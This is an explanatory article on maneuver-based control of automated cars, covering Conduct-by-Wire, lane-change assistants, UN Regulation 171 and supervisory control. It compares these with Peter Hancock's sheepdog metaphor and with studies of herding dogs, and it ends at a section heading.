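# Maneuver-based control and the sheepdog metaphor: directing autonomous machines by high-level commands

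## Commanding a machine instead of steering it

In maneuver-based control, a person operates an automated vehicle by selecting a maneuver, such as a lane change or a turn, and the machine plans and executes the movements without the person steering or using the pedals. Engineers have worked on the idea mainly for cars, notably in the German research concept Conduct-by-Wire, and related schemes exist for supervising distant vehicles and groups of robots. The human-factors researcher Peter Hancock compared this relationship between person and machine to that between a shepherd and a sheepdog, in which the shepherd sets the target and the dog carries out the subtasks on its own.

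Some cars on sale already work this way for a single maneuver. A driver on a motorway, with distance control and steering assistance switched on, comes up behind a truck and taps the indicator lever to the left. If the sensors detect nothing in the next lane, the car steers itself across while a green arrow flashes in the display. Mercedes-Benz calls the function Active Lane Change Assist. According to its manual, the car must be on a motorway or a similar fast road, at roughly 80 to 180 km/h, with a broken line between the lanes and no vehicle or obstacle alongside. The sensors must also have detected a vehicle at a suitable distance behind the car since it last started, presumably to show that they work at that range.

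The driver in this example decided that the truck was too slow, that overtaking was worthwhile, on which side to pass and roughly when. The car determined the exact moment of crossing, the path, the steering along it and the point at which to settle into the new lane. Either could prevent the lane change. The car does not start the maneuver if it detects an obstacle, and it breaks off if one appears later or if the driver lets go of the wheel, steers hard or against the maneuver, or pushes the lever the other way. Mercedes-Benz warns that the system cannot always tell whether the lane is free and may start to move into an occupied one, so the driver still has to look over their shoulder.

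International rules now cover this arrangement. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the approval requirements for systems that assist with both steering and speed. It allows a driver-initiated maneuver to begin only when the driver has explicitly commanded it and it is safe to begin. The driver remains responsible throughout.

### Navigation, guidance and stabilization

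Splitting driving into levels makes it clearer what the driver handed over. The German engineer Edmund Donges distinguished three levels. Navigation is choosing the route. Guidance is choosing maneuvers and a target speed. Stabilization is the steering, braking and accelerating that keep the car on its intended path. A route may last an hour and a maneuver some seconds, while steering corrections are almost continuous. Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, treat navigation as a planning process and count only guidance and stabilization as the dynamic part of driving. They also compare Donges's model with John Michon's, which makes much the same division into strategic, tactical and operational levels. In the UN regulation, which uses Michon's last two terms, tactical functions are the real-time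 planning and choice of maneuvers, and operational functions are the basic control actions that move the vehicle.

The driver issues a maneuver command at the guidance level. They continue the tactical work but give up the operational work, at least during the maneuver.

Dividing the task there fits how people drive. Altendorf and colleagues connect the levels of driving with Jens Rasmussen's account of human behavior, in which skill-based behavior runs automatically, rule-based behavior deals with frequent situations and knowledge-based behavior deals with complex and unfamiliar ones. An experienced driver's steering is largely skill-based, so few people could state the steering angles of their last lane change, though they could all name the maneuver. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner/outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors concepts*,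 rely on this when they design the automation itself. They divide its work into four levels by splitting Donges's guidance in two. The upper part consists of maneuvers, which they describe as relationships in time and space that also mean something to drivers, such as "overtake!" In the lower part, a short-term planner turns the maneuver into a trajectory, the precise path for the next moments. Under this division, maneuver-based control leaves the choice of maneuver to the person and gives the machine everything from the trajectory down.

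The word "maneuver" has a wide and a narrow sense. UNECE uses the narrow one, in which a maneuver is a change of trajectory that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Several such changes count as one maneuver if they follow closely and serve one tactical goal, such as a lane change combined with crossing an intersection. Staying in lane is not a maneuver in this sense, but Flemisch and colleagues use the wide sense and count "follow right lane!" as one. A car controlled continuously by maneuver commands needs the wide sense, because some command from the driver must be in force even when nothing changes.

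### The driver as supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the general form of this relation supervisory control. A person intermittently instructs, monitors and corrects a machine that runs the control loop itself, repeatedly measuring, comparing and correcting. A lane-keeping system measures the car's position in the lane, compares it with the target position, turns the wheel slightly and measures again. In manual driving, the driver's eyes and hands complete this cycle. In the motorway example, the camera, computer and steering motor complete it, and the driver changes the target.

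Sheridan worked out the idea for machines in places where people cannot easily go, such as space and the deep sea. The first difficulty was delay. An operator on Earth who moves a distant mechanical arm by hand sees the result of each movement late, and has to move, wait and move again. If the machine senses and corrects its own movements, the operator only has to send instructions, and a late instruction does much less damage than a late correction. Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the method also had advantages where there was no delay, because avoiding a collision or a dropped object could require quicker reactions than a distant operator has.

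The person and the machine exchange more than control signals. The person sends goals, constraints, plans, suggestions and orders. The machine reports what it has accomplished and what difficulties it has met, and sends raw sensor data on request. Sheridan took the term from the way a human supervisor directs a human subordinate. He notes that the subordinate need not be remote, so a supervisor can sit in the car as well as in a control room.

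He sorts the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. On the motorway, the driver plans for a few seconds, looking at the truck and the traffic behind before deciding to overtake, and then instructs the car with one movement of a lever. Monitoring takes up nearly all the remaining time, since the driver has to watch the lane, the mirrors and the display for signs that the car has misjudged something. Learning is slower, and it may take some weeks before the driver knows that the function tends to stop working in heavy spray or shortly after a slip road, both of which Mercedes-Benz lists among its limits. The driver may then stop asking for lane changes in those conditions.

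Interventions range from cancelling a command to a takeover, in which the person resumes steering and braking. How easily a driver can cancel depends on the design. Kia's *Highway Lane Change Assist operating* describes an indicator lever with two positions. With the lever in one of them, the driver can cancel the lane change by returning it to neutral, but only until the car reaches the new lane. Turning the steering wheel is a more dependable way to intervene, at least under the UN regulation, which requires the driver's steering input to override the system's and caps the force needed at 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms.

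### Sharing control and trading it

A supervisor who occasionally takes the wheel is taking turns with the machine. People and machines can also work at the same time, and the difference matters for most arguments about automated driving. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) define sharing control as human and computer working on the same task at the same time, and trading control as working "on the same task at different times".

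Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, is the standard driving example of traded control, because at any moment either the driver or the system regulates the speed. The usual example of shared control is haptic steering, in which a motor adds force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, and the two forces together turn the wheels. Advocates of haptic shared control favor it because it keeps the driver involved and able to catch the automation's errors. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that a driver with haptic steering and adaptive cruise control shares control of the steering with the system but trades control of the speed. If a gas pedal that pushes back replaces the cruise control, the driver shares control of both.

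The literature uses these words loosely. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found little agreement even on what shared control is. Their definition, as de Winter and colleagues report it, requires a person and a machine to act together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning does not qualify, because the driver still has to decide and act without help. Neither does the computer that steadies an unstable fighter aircraft, because no pilot could do that unaided. De Winter and colleagues add that many authors use "shared control" for any imperfect automation that needs a human, although the human is only monitoring and control is in fact traded.

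By the strict definition, maneuver-based control is mostly traded control, because the car does the steering when it changes lanes. The driver of the Mercedes has to keep their hands on the wheel to show attention and be ready to take over, not to share the steering, and a firm push on the wheel ends the maneuver. The guidance level is less clear-cut, since driver and car both judge whether the lane change is a good idea and each can stop it. Altendorf and colleagues reserve "shared control" for operational actions such as steering, and call joint work on choosing maneuvers "cooperation", which can take place without shared control. Their usage has the advantage of not counting a refused command as sharing.

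### Levels of automation, and why one scale is too few

Sheridan and Verplank's report is also the source of a widely cited ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person decides and does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer presents options, first a full set, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterward. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

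Carmakers and regulators use another scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels: 0 (no driving automation), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial automation), 3 (conditional automation), 4 (high automation) and 5 (full automation). The levels describe how much of the driving a system performs and how far it relies on a human, and they do not correspond to navigation, guidance and stabilization. The most important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, which includes the motorway lane change, the system can steer and regulate speed together, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The driver may disengage from the driving task only at Level 3 and above, and only while the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for.

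A maneuver command doesn't fit well on either scale. The UN regulation distinguishes three ways in which a maneuver can begin: the driver commands it, the driver confirms a proposal from the system, or the system starts it after giving notice. The second fits level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the third is close to level 6. No level fits the first. Levels 2 to 6 don't apply because the computer suggested nothing, and level 1 doesn't apply because the computer does nothing at that level. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person, describes the steering adequately but leaves out the driver's command.

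The SAE scale fails in a different way, by putting all three cases at Level 2. A car that changes lanes when told to gets the same number as one that changes lanes on its own initiative, although the driver does much more of the guidance in the first. The 2024 regulation left its detailed requirements for system-initiated maneuvers to be added later. *UN R171* (2024), a proposal for a first series of amendments that has since been adopted, introduced provisions for them. At a later session of the responsible UNECE working party, Norway's representative objected that hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The objection concerns how closely the driver attends and who chooses the maneuver, but the SAE level does not show who chooses.

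Altendorf and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single scale that combines control of the vehicle, responsibility for it, the authority to switch modes, and the machine's capabilities. These need not change together. At Level 2, for example, the machine has most of the control, but the driver has all of the responsibility.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that a one-dimensional scale of automation teaches designers that every gain in automation reduces human control. He puts the two on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation, and a mousetrap is low on both. He thinks most designs for complex and poorly understood tasks should aim to be high on both. Surgical robots already are, and their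 automation lets surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. He also identifies danger zones at the extremes. One is excessive automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had neither a description of its automatic flight-control system in the manual nor training in how to override it. The other is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would have prevented.

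Maneuver commands fit this scheme much better. The car is highly automated, since it senses, plans and steers, but it does not leave its lane until the driver tells it to. The check before the lane change protects against a careless command, and the driver can cancel the maneuver if the car makes a mistake.

Some researchers would discard levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such frameworks offer useful input to the design of highly automated systems, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Flemisch and colleagues keep a single spectrum, from manual to fully automated, because it is quick to explain, though they concede that it simplifies strongly. Using it for quick explanations seems fair. The SAE levels are also hard to avoid in discussions of what a driver may legally do.

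However, Shneiderman's second axis also has a weakness, because it treats human control as a single quantity. A driver who commands maneuvers has a lot of control at the guidance level but very little at the stabilization level, so it is better to assess each level of driving separately. The driver's control also depends on how much they can command. In the Mercedes, they can command one maneuver, to the left or right, on one kind of road.

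## Hancock's sheepdog metaphor and what real herding shows

A shepherd also directs a dog with a short list of commands, though it is longer than the Mercedes driver's. The psychologist Peter Hancock (2009) built a chapter of *Mind, Machine and Morality*, "The sheepdog and the Japanese garden", around this comparison. The chapter is about systems in which a person and a machine act together to reach a defined goal. In the abstract, Hancock uses the sheepdog as a metaphor for how people and machines will interact in the near future, and the Japanese garden for how a system can succeed in its environment.

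Considering the two together fits his wider argument that researchers should study the person, the system and the environment as one unit. He doubts that understanding human cognition alone will take designers as far as they hope. For future interfaces, he looks to virtual reality and to ecological psychology, which studies perception and action in relation to their surroundings.

The environment deserves its own metaphor, the garden, because it affects how much direction a machine needs. The Mercedes can change lanes on command partly because a motorway has broken lines and no oncoming traffic. Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, an article on the past and prospects of driving, gives a much older example. At Carisbrooke Castle in England, donkeys walked in a wheel to raise a bucket from a very deep well. Once they had learned to do this, they needed little human attention because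 the wheel left them almost nothing else to do.

The sheepdog metaphor may be older than Hancock's 2009 book, since he had already published several of the book's other chapters, or at least essays with the same titles. "Teleology for technology" came out in 1995. "Men without machines" followed in 1997 in his *Essays on the Future of Human-Machine Systems*, and *On The Future of Work* was a magazine article the same year. None of this shows that the metaphor appeared in the *Essays*. The sheepdog chapter's abstract refers to a 2002 paper, so Hancock wrote or revised at least the abstract after the *Essays* came out. The earliest secure date for the metaphor is therefore 2009.

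### The parts of the comparison

Hancock does not say in the abstract what the flock or the whistle stands for, so the mapping below is an interpretation. One column covers cars, and the other covers control rooms and robot groups, where other researchers have applied herding.

| In the field | In a car driven by maneuver commands | In a control room or a robot group |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | Driver | Operator |
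| Dog | Sensors, planning software, steering and brakes | Control software, or a robot that guides the others |
| Flock | The car's own motion, or the traffic around it | The industrial process, or the guided robots |
| Field, gates and pen | Road, lanes, traffic rules and destination | Plant or work area and its limits |
| Whistle or shout | Indicator lever, button or spoken command | Console or portable device |
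| The dog's posture and movement | Display, warning sounds and the car's movement | Status displays and alarms |

The flock is the hardest part of the metaphor to apply to a car. Sheep are a third party with their own reactions, and the dog's job is to influence them, whereas a car that changes lanes on command mostly controls itself. Calling the car's body the flock is a stretch, because it has no will and obeys fairly predictable physics. The surrounding traffic is more like a flock, since other drivers react to a merging car and may brake or close the gap, but the car isn't meant to herd them. The metaphor fits the control room better, because the software there acts on something separate from itself that can drift or get out of control.

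Robotics researchers also use the words differently. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (Long, Sammut and colleagues, 2019) surveys work in which the "shepherd" is usually the artificial sheepdog, an agent that steers a group of simpler agents, and there may be no human involved.

### Intention, and Hancock's later view of driving

In the mapping above, the shepherd supplies the purpose of the work. The sheepdog is a useful example because it has plenty of skill and some purposes of its own, but the shepherd decides where the sheep end up. Hancock names intention in the chapter's abstract as a critical issue in designing and operating systems, and the publisher introduces the book by asking who provides the intentions and goals of the human-machine partnership. On his website, Hancock presents purpose and process as inseparable and adds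 that rational progress depends on stating purposes openly.

Hancock's later work makes that arrangement look less secure. In his commentary *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, Richard Harper disputes what he considers Hancock's most important claim, that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. If Hancock is right, the comparison with a dog will become closer over time, because the person will have to manage a partner with its own aims. The dispute doesn't affect current lane-change functions, which pursue whatever objectives the manufacturer gave them.

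In his 2020 article on driving, Hancock observes that the demands on early drivers varied with the intelligence of their animals. Oxen were sturdy but showed little independent intention, whereas drivers could control sled dogs less closely. He writes that some animals, under rigid enough constraints, could work almost independently of their human supervisor, so autonomous transport in some form has existed for a long time.

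Hancock also attacks the assumption, which he finds behind the SAE levels, that a person must lose whatever control a machine gains. He cites Shneiderman, who made a similar case with his two axes, and adds that the assumption is convincing only while people think about controlling the vehicle from moment to moment. Across transport as a whole, he argues, human and machine can both have more control than before. He would like designers to treat machines as team-mates, not substitutes. A shepherd with a good dog, for example, has less control over the dog's steps than over their own, but can move a flock that no one could move on foot without a dog.

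Hancock's other arguments in the same article weigh against putting a driver in the shepherd's role. He argues that drivers at SAE Levels 2 and 3 become passive monitors, and that people are extremely poor at monitoring because they respond more slowly and miss more signals the longer they watch. He doubts that a driver who has stopped steering can take over in time when something goes wrong on a busy or fast road. Crews of ships, and to a lesser extent airliners, usually have more time to react.

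If carmakers do adopt these levels, Hancock suggests a scheme from aviation called command by negation. The automation signals that it is taking command, and the person responds only to object. This comes close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and is nearly the reverse of maneuver-based control, where nothing happens until the driver asks. Hancock doesn't expect even this scheme to last, because he thinks people on the road will eventually have too little time to intervene.

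He also thinks highly of the skill that the driver would hand over. The United States had 1.13 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2018. Hancock reasons that if researchers could count every time two vehicles might have collided but did not, human reliability would turn out to be well above 99.9999 percent. That figure is a guess, and he concedes that nobody has worked out the number of non-collisions. Herding differs in that a collie is obviously faster than a shepherd, whereas the advantage of automated steering over human steering requires evidence. Writing in 2020, before driverless taxis had covered much distance, Hancock asked for comparisons under identical conditions.

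He forecasts that human driving will shrink to a hobby, much like running steam trains, and that commercial transport will automate first. If he is right, the driver who commands maneuvers is a temporary role, and any remaining shepherds will more likely work in control rooms than in cars.

### What a handler tells the dog

Sheepdog trials are a convenient test of the metaphor because their rules set out what the dog has to do. Long and colleagues summarize the International Sheep Dog Society's rules. The handler stands at a post and gives an order, and the dog runs out along a pear-shaped curve that widens as it nears the sheep. It should finish behind them at what handlers call the point of balance, far enough away not to disturb them and close enough to control them. The dog then gets the sheep moving in an orderly way, which is called the "lift". It fetches them through a pair of gates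 to the handler and then drives them away through other gates. Towards the end, handler and dog separate some sheep from the rest and pen the flock, and the handler shuts the gate.

The commands are few. Long and colleagues reproduce a list of nine:

- "Come-bye" sends the dog clockwise around the flock, and "away to me" sends it counterclockwise.
- "Walk up" brings it toward the nearest sheep.
- "Steady" slows it down.
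- "Get back" moves it away from the flock.
- "Lie down" and "stay" stop it.
- "Look back" sends it off to find other sheep.
- "That will do" calls it back to the handler.

These commands tell the dog how to move in relation to the sheep, and the handler has to work out how the sheep will respond. No whistle means "put them in the pen". The usual summary of the metaphor, in which the shepherd sets a target and the dog finds the way, therefore gives the trial dog too much freedom. "Come-bye" is about as specific as "change to the left lane". The handler decides the plan and leaves the path and footwork to the dog. In the terms used for driving, the course of gates is the navigation task, the commands belong to guidance, and the dog does the stabilization and a fair amount of the guidance.

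Researchers who have studied handlers describe a similar division of labor. The anthropologist Marcus Baynes-Rock writes that the human has the executive role and knows the goal, while the dog micromanages the sheep. He draws on Paul Keil, who argues in *Human-Sheepdog Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2015) that a dog could not manage a trial on its own and that the handler makes up for the dog's cognitive limits. Much of the handler's skill lies in judging pressure, meaning how strongly the dog's presence should push the sheep and from which side. Long and colleagues remark that Keil concentrated on this mental help and left out the physical help the dog gives the handler.

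A driver who dislikes what the car is doing can take over by grabbing the steering wheel, but a handler at the post can only send the dog another signal. The exceptions are separating and penning the sheep, when the handler works beside the dog and, for a minute or so, they share the task instead of trading it.

A herding dog has to do more than carry out commands. *'Man-sheep-dog'* (Keil and Downey, 2012) describes a handler in New South Wales, Damian Wilson, and his border collie, Whiskey. In their competitions, they work three sheep that nobody has herded before, and the handler loses points for breaking out of a slow, measured walk. The dog has to anticipate the sheep and have some grasp of what it and the handler are trying to do. Wilson relied on Whiskey to sense how stressed the sheep were and how close to bolting, and *'Man-sheep-dog'* concludes that the dog was "not simply a tool".

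To demonstrate this, Wilson deliberately gave a bad command. Adam Van Arsdale recounts the episode in *Interspecies perception*. Wilson sent Whiskey clockwise around the three sheep, a move likely to make them bolt. The dog held back until Wilson insisted, and when it started to come round, the sheep got away. Wilson later described this as an argument in which Whiskey had warned him and been proved right. That was his interpretation of the dog's behavior, and his own signals were whistles, shouts and gestures. He also knew what he wanted the demonstration to show. Even on a cautious reading, the dog hesitated over a bad order before obeying it, and a handler who knew what to look for could see the hesitation. The Mercedes is stricter in that it won't start a lane change if it has detected an obstacle. But it checks for conditions that its engineers listed in advance, while Whiskey was responding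 to the mood of three unfamiliar sheep.

Sheepdog trials are a sport, which limits what they can show about ordinary work. Many shepherds criticize the trial collie and prefer another type of dog. A dog gathering sheep on a distant hillside, perhaps out of sight, must decide far more for itself than one working within earshot of its handler.

### One shepherd's account

The most direct attempt to turn herding into design advice concerns control rooms, such as those for power, water or emergency services. In *Man's (and Sheep's) Best Friend*, Mentler, Flegel and colleagues (2022) looked for a metaphor for cooperation between operators and software in rooms where portable and wearable devices supplement the fixed workstations. Two of the researchers began with the horse metaphor, which compares driver and automation to rider and horse. They then looked for a kind of cooperation between people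 and animals that involves many partly independent elements, and settled on sheep herding. They reviewed the literature and searched for experts who had won competitions. Five had published contact details, and one agreed to an interview.

She had worked with dogs for more than forty years, succeeded at international trials, and looked after hundreds of sheep on more than 5,000 acres with only her dogs to help. The researchers spoke to her by video for just under an hour. They asked how she trained dogs, how she and the dogs communicated, what limits each side's tasks had, and whether a dog would ever disregard a command for a better reason. They drew eleven factors from her answers that make the cooperation succeed.

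She said that not every dog can herd, because the work requires stamina, intelligence, good hearing, a desire to listen and an instinct for working on its own initiative. Even a talented dog takes about eighteen months to two years to learn, and she allowed another year for it to gain experience.

Several more are about communication. The human has to learn the dog's language of posture, gesture and sound, and teach the dog how to communicate with the sheep. She learned how to do this by watching her pack of fifteen dogs interact. She also thought communication had to be fair, with firm boundaries as well as affection, and that dogs read humans much better than humans read dogs.

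The handler must have authority as leader of the pack, or one of the dogs will hunt and kill the sheep. Yet she described herself as a manager, not a boss. She gave each dog the tasks that suited it and said that her dogs "are allowed to think". The remaining factors are that a dog reacts without weighing whether its reaction is right, that an experienced dog uses its initiative, and that the bond improves the longer the two work together. The first of these seems to conflict with her statement that the dogs are allowed to think, and the researchers do not explain the difference. She may have meant fast reflexes in one case and longer tasks in the other.

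The most useful part of the study is her example of initiative. A sheep was stuck upside down in a hole, and the dog would not leave it until she came over to look. No command covers this, but the dog noticed a problem it could not fix, stopped what it was doing and got her attention. Sheridan's supervisory control similarly calls for the machine to report the difficulties it meets. Engineers can program a machine to report the faults they foresee, but they are unlikely to foresee a problem as unusual as this one.

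Mentler and colleagues draw sensible but fairly general advice from herding, most of which a designer could have reached without the comparison. Because a herder needs a suitable dog, they say software must be reliable, secure and usable. Because training is slow, they recommend testing new forms of cooperation in simulators for longer than usual. They conclude from the points about language that operators need to understand what the software can and cannot do, and that the software should be able to register the operators' condition and workflow. They also say that operators should stay in charge and delegate, and should be able to report bad suggestions directly.

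The researchers acknowledge that one person's impressions may color findings from a single interview, and that other handlers might name other factors. They also warn that a metaphor can break down at a bad moment in safety-critical work, and that they may have settled on this one too early. They had not yet built anything with it. The eleven factors are best taken as an expert's description of her own work, and their application to control rooms as untested proposals.

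### What a dog has that a machine lacks

The shepherd takes a hunting animal and bends its instincts, as the woman in the interview put it, toward managing sheep. The dog's motives may still differ from hers. *Interspecies Distributed Cognition* (Neemeh, Favela and Amon, 2018) gives the example of drug-sniffing dogs. Trainers teach the dog to associate the smell of certain drugs with a toy, so the dog is looking for its ball while the officer is looking for drugs. The search works because the training makes both goals lead to the same suitcase. An engineer also has to make a machine's objective coincide with what its user wants, and can get this wrong, but doesn't have to redirect a predator's instincts.

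Neemeh and colleagues ask when a human and a dog count as one thinking system, and their criteria help show where the machine fits. The system must have a task, its parts must continuously shape one another's behavior, and at least two of them must be agents. They define an agent as something that can direct its attention, solve new problems under uncertainty, deal with others, and hold back an action for a later goal. An agent also needs real choices, which a person tracking a deer has but an ant following a scent trail hardly does.

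By this test, the lane-change function is closer to the ant, since it can only start, finish or abandon a single maneuver. A vehicle that finds its own way across a city has far more options, so the comparison with a dog fits better as machines become more capable.

The bond between a person and a dog is harder to engineer into a machine than the dog's ability to make choices. Neemeh and colleagues note that dogs respond to people's gaze, gestures, posture and voice, and react to their owners' happiness or distress. In a bonded pair, oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, rises in both human and dog. Neemeh and colleagues suggest that such close teamwork may require a long shared evolutionary history. Wolves and dingoes, which people never fully domesticated, lack that history.

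A car receives much less from its driver. In the motorway lane change, it registers the movement of a lever, some force on the steering wheel and whether the driver's hands are on it. It cannot tell a confident command from a doubtful one, though a dog might hear the difference in its handler's voice. Hancock identifies a similar gap between automated cars and other road users. Drivers use eye contact and courtesy to settle many small conflicts, such as who goes first at an unregulated intersection. In 2020, he saw little sign that manufacturers were building this implicit knowledge into their software.

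Training differs as well. The handler in the interview had trained her own dogs and got to know them over that long process. A driver gets a finished car and a manual, more like someone who buys a trained sheepdog, which can cost as much as 25,000 Australian dollars according to Long and colleagues. The buyer and the dog still have to get used to each other, but the driver has to do all the adapting unless the manufacturer changes the software. After such a change, some of what the driver has learned may no longer hold.

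The machine has some advantages over the dog. Mercedes-Benz can state the speeds and road types for which it designed its lane-change function, and what a driver learns about the function in one car should largely apply to other cars with the same equipment and software. A breeder can't specify a collie's abilities in this way or promise that what a handler learns about one dog will apply to its littermates.

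Unlike a driver, a handler also watches the whole flock from outside the action, and a mistake usually means that some sheep run off. The driver sits inside the vehicle they are commanding, sees the traffic from within, and may have a second or two before a mistake becomes a crash. A person supervising distant vehicles is in a position more like the handler's, but sees the field only through cameras and maps.

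### Two separate lines of work

There is no good evidence that either Hancock's sheepdog metaphor, which appeared in a 2009 book, or the maneuver commands for cars that engineers in Darmstadt were developing at about the same time led to the other. The Darmstadt engineers and their colleagues were publishing on cooperative automation in 2009, so the book is unlikely to have been their starting point. Engineers usually discuss other metaphors for shared control of vehicles, such as rider and horse, flight instructor and student, or two people carrying an awkward object. At least one journal article cites both a Conduct-by-Wire paper and an experiment on semi-automated systems that Hancock published in 2013, but it does not cite the 2009 book.

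Later work on herding and machines doesn't stem from Hancock's either. Mentler and colleagues arrived at the sheepdog metaphor from the horse metaphor and do not cite him. Long and colleagues trace robotic herding to other sources, including a late-1990s project that built a robot to herd ducks.

The resemblance between Hancock's metaphor and maneuver-based control probably comes more from a shared background in Sheridan's work on supervisory control. Hancock credits Sheridan with much of the thinking behind levels of automation. Someone looking for a familiar picture of supervisory control could easily think of a shepherd, and applying supervisory control to a car soon requires deciding which commands the driver should be able to give.

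## The maneuver commands and structure of Conduct-by-Wire

Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and his co-author Heuss outlined an answer in a 2005 overview of by-wire controls. In a by-wire car, electrical signals replace the mechanical link between the driver's controls and the steering or brakes, so designers can use controls other than a steering wheel and pedals. *Conduct-by-wire* (Winner and Hakuli, 2006) presented a concept for future cars that combined this technology with driver assistance systems. The name comes from the verb "to conduct". The German Research Foundation funded two projects on the concept, and work at Darmstadt continued for about a decade. *Menschbezogener Umgang mit Systemstörungen bei teilautomatisierter manöverbasierter Fahrzeugführung* (Pfromm, 2016) dealt with malfunctions in cars of this kind.

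Two other Darmstadt dissertations describe the concept in detail. Geyer (2013), in *Entwicklung und Evaluierung eines kooperativen Interaktionskonzepts an Entscheidungspunkten für die teilautomatisierte, manöverbasierte*, worked out how driver and car could decide together at junctions. Franz (2014), in *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen*, developed the driver's interface and described a version of the system for motorways, country roads and cities.

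In 1918, long before the technology existed, a writer named Claudy, whom Geyer quotes, imagined people driving from a small control board on their lap, with a finger lever for steering, so that driving would become "a mental, not a physical, exercise".

### Why the driver kept the choice of maneuver

By the mid-2000s, a well-equipped car could keep its distance from the car ahead and warn the driver about vehicles in the blind spot. But manufacturers had developed these functions separately, each with its own controls, display and limits, so the driver had to work out from all of them what the car as a whole was doing. Franz gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control in the right-hand lane of a motorway who starts to move left. The car ahead brakes hard while another car is in the left blind spot. Ranking the warnings by importance, as other researchers had proposed, doesn't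 help here because the driver has to react to both.

Winner and his colleagues wanted all the assistance functions to work as one system with one interface. When the driver asks for a lane change, the car can use its distance control, lane keeping and blind-spot sensors together, and the driver does not need to know which of them is active. Geyer adds that the car no longer has to infer the driver's intention, as other researchers were trying to make it do, because the driver expresses it in the command.

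A fully automated car would also have solved the problem of separate systems, but Geyer saw two obstacles. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, and nobody had a satisfactory way to test and approve a fully automated car for public roads. In Geyer's view, a car that takes maneuver commands complied with the convention because the driver remained responsible.

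Geyer also had a technical reason for involving the driver. A sensor system can report an object that does not exist or miss one that does, and reducing one error increases the other. Designers of fully automated cars generally accepted more false alarms, and their software then had to work through the alternatives in order of increasing risk, which took time. A person can often see at once that a supposed obstacle is harmless. Geyer also saw a warning in aviation, where automation made flying safer, but crews lost some of their skills and had too little to do in routine flight and too much in an emergency.

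The legal and testing arguments are weaker now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The argument about human judgment depends on how good the sensors are, so it has probably weakened somewhat too. A driver may still want to choose the maneuvers, but that wasn't the main reason the Darmstadt engineers gave.

Franz divides the work between driver and car by splitting the handling of any event into detecting, recognizing, deciding and acting. Both driver and car detect and recognize, since people are good at visual patterns and radar picks up things people cannot see. The car makes decisions that follow fixed rules, and the driver makes the rest. The car then acts while the driver watches for mistakes. Franz based this division on lists of what people and machines each do better, and acknowledges a standard criticism that such lists treat strengths as fixed and overlook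 the new tasks automation creates for people, such as watching for the car's mistakes.

### The maneuver catalogue

To find out which commands drivers need, the Darmstadt researchers showed people videos of traffic from the driver's viewpoint and asked them to name the driver's decisions. The participants named maneuvers such as turning left but took others for granted. After a maneuver, they expected the car to follow the road, brake and move off again without further instructions.

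The resulting maneuver catalogue, the fixed set of maneuvers and adjustable parameters that a person can command, is short:

| Maneuver or parameter | Options | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the road, including braking, waiting and moving off | None | Default |
| Go straight on | None | Driver's command |
| Change lane | Left or right | Driver's command |
| Turn | Left or right | Driver's command |
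| Desired speed | Any speed the system allows | Driver's setting |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds | Driver's setting |
| Position in the lane | Center, or 10 or 20 percent of the lane's width to either side | Driver's setting |

At 100 km/h, the shortest time gap equals a distance of about 28 meters and the longest about 69. In a lane 3.25 meters wide, the largest sideways offset is 65 centimeters. Excluding speed, the settings allow only twenty combinations.

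Following the road counts as a maneuver here, in the wide sense that Flemisch and colleagues also use. There is no standard list of maneuvers. Jatzkowski observes in *Zum Fahrmanoeverbegriff im Kontext automatisierter* that researchers often use "driving maneuver" without defining it and disagree about which maneuvers exist. Even the two Darmstadt dissertations differ, because Geyer includes turning around at a junction, which Franz's catalogue omits.

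A default maneuver needs rules for places where the road offers a choice and the driver has said nothing. On a motorway that forks, for example, the car has to take one branch, because stopping would be dangerous. Franz gives these rules:

- On a priority road, the car follows the priority road.
- On any other road, it continues straight ahead.
- If there is no way straight ahead, it stops in a city. On a country road or motorway, it takes the path furthest to the right.
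- Where one lane becomes several, it takes the leftmost in a city and the rightmost elsewhere.

The rightward choices follow from the German rule to keep right. The designers chose the leftward one themselves because they assumed that something blocks the right-hand lane more often in cities.

The rules are also the reason the catalogue needs a command for going straight on. In Germany, a priority road can bend at a junction while a lesser road continues ahead, and a car without instructions would follow the bend. So a driver has to know the default to know when to give a command, and one who has not noticed the priority sign may be surprised when the car turns.

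### From command to steering angle

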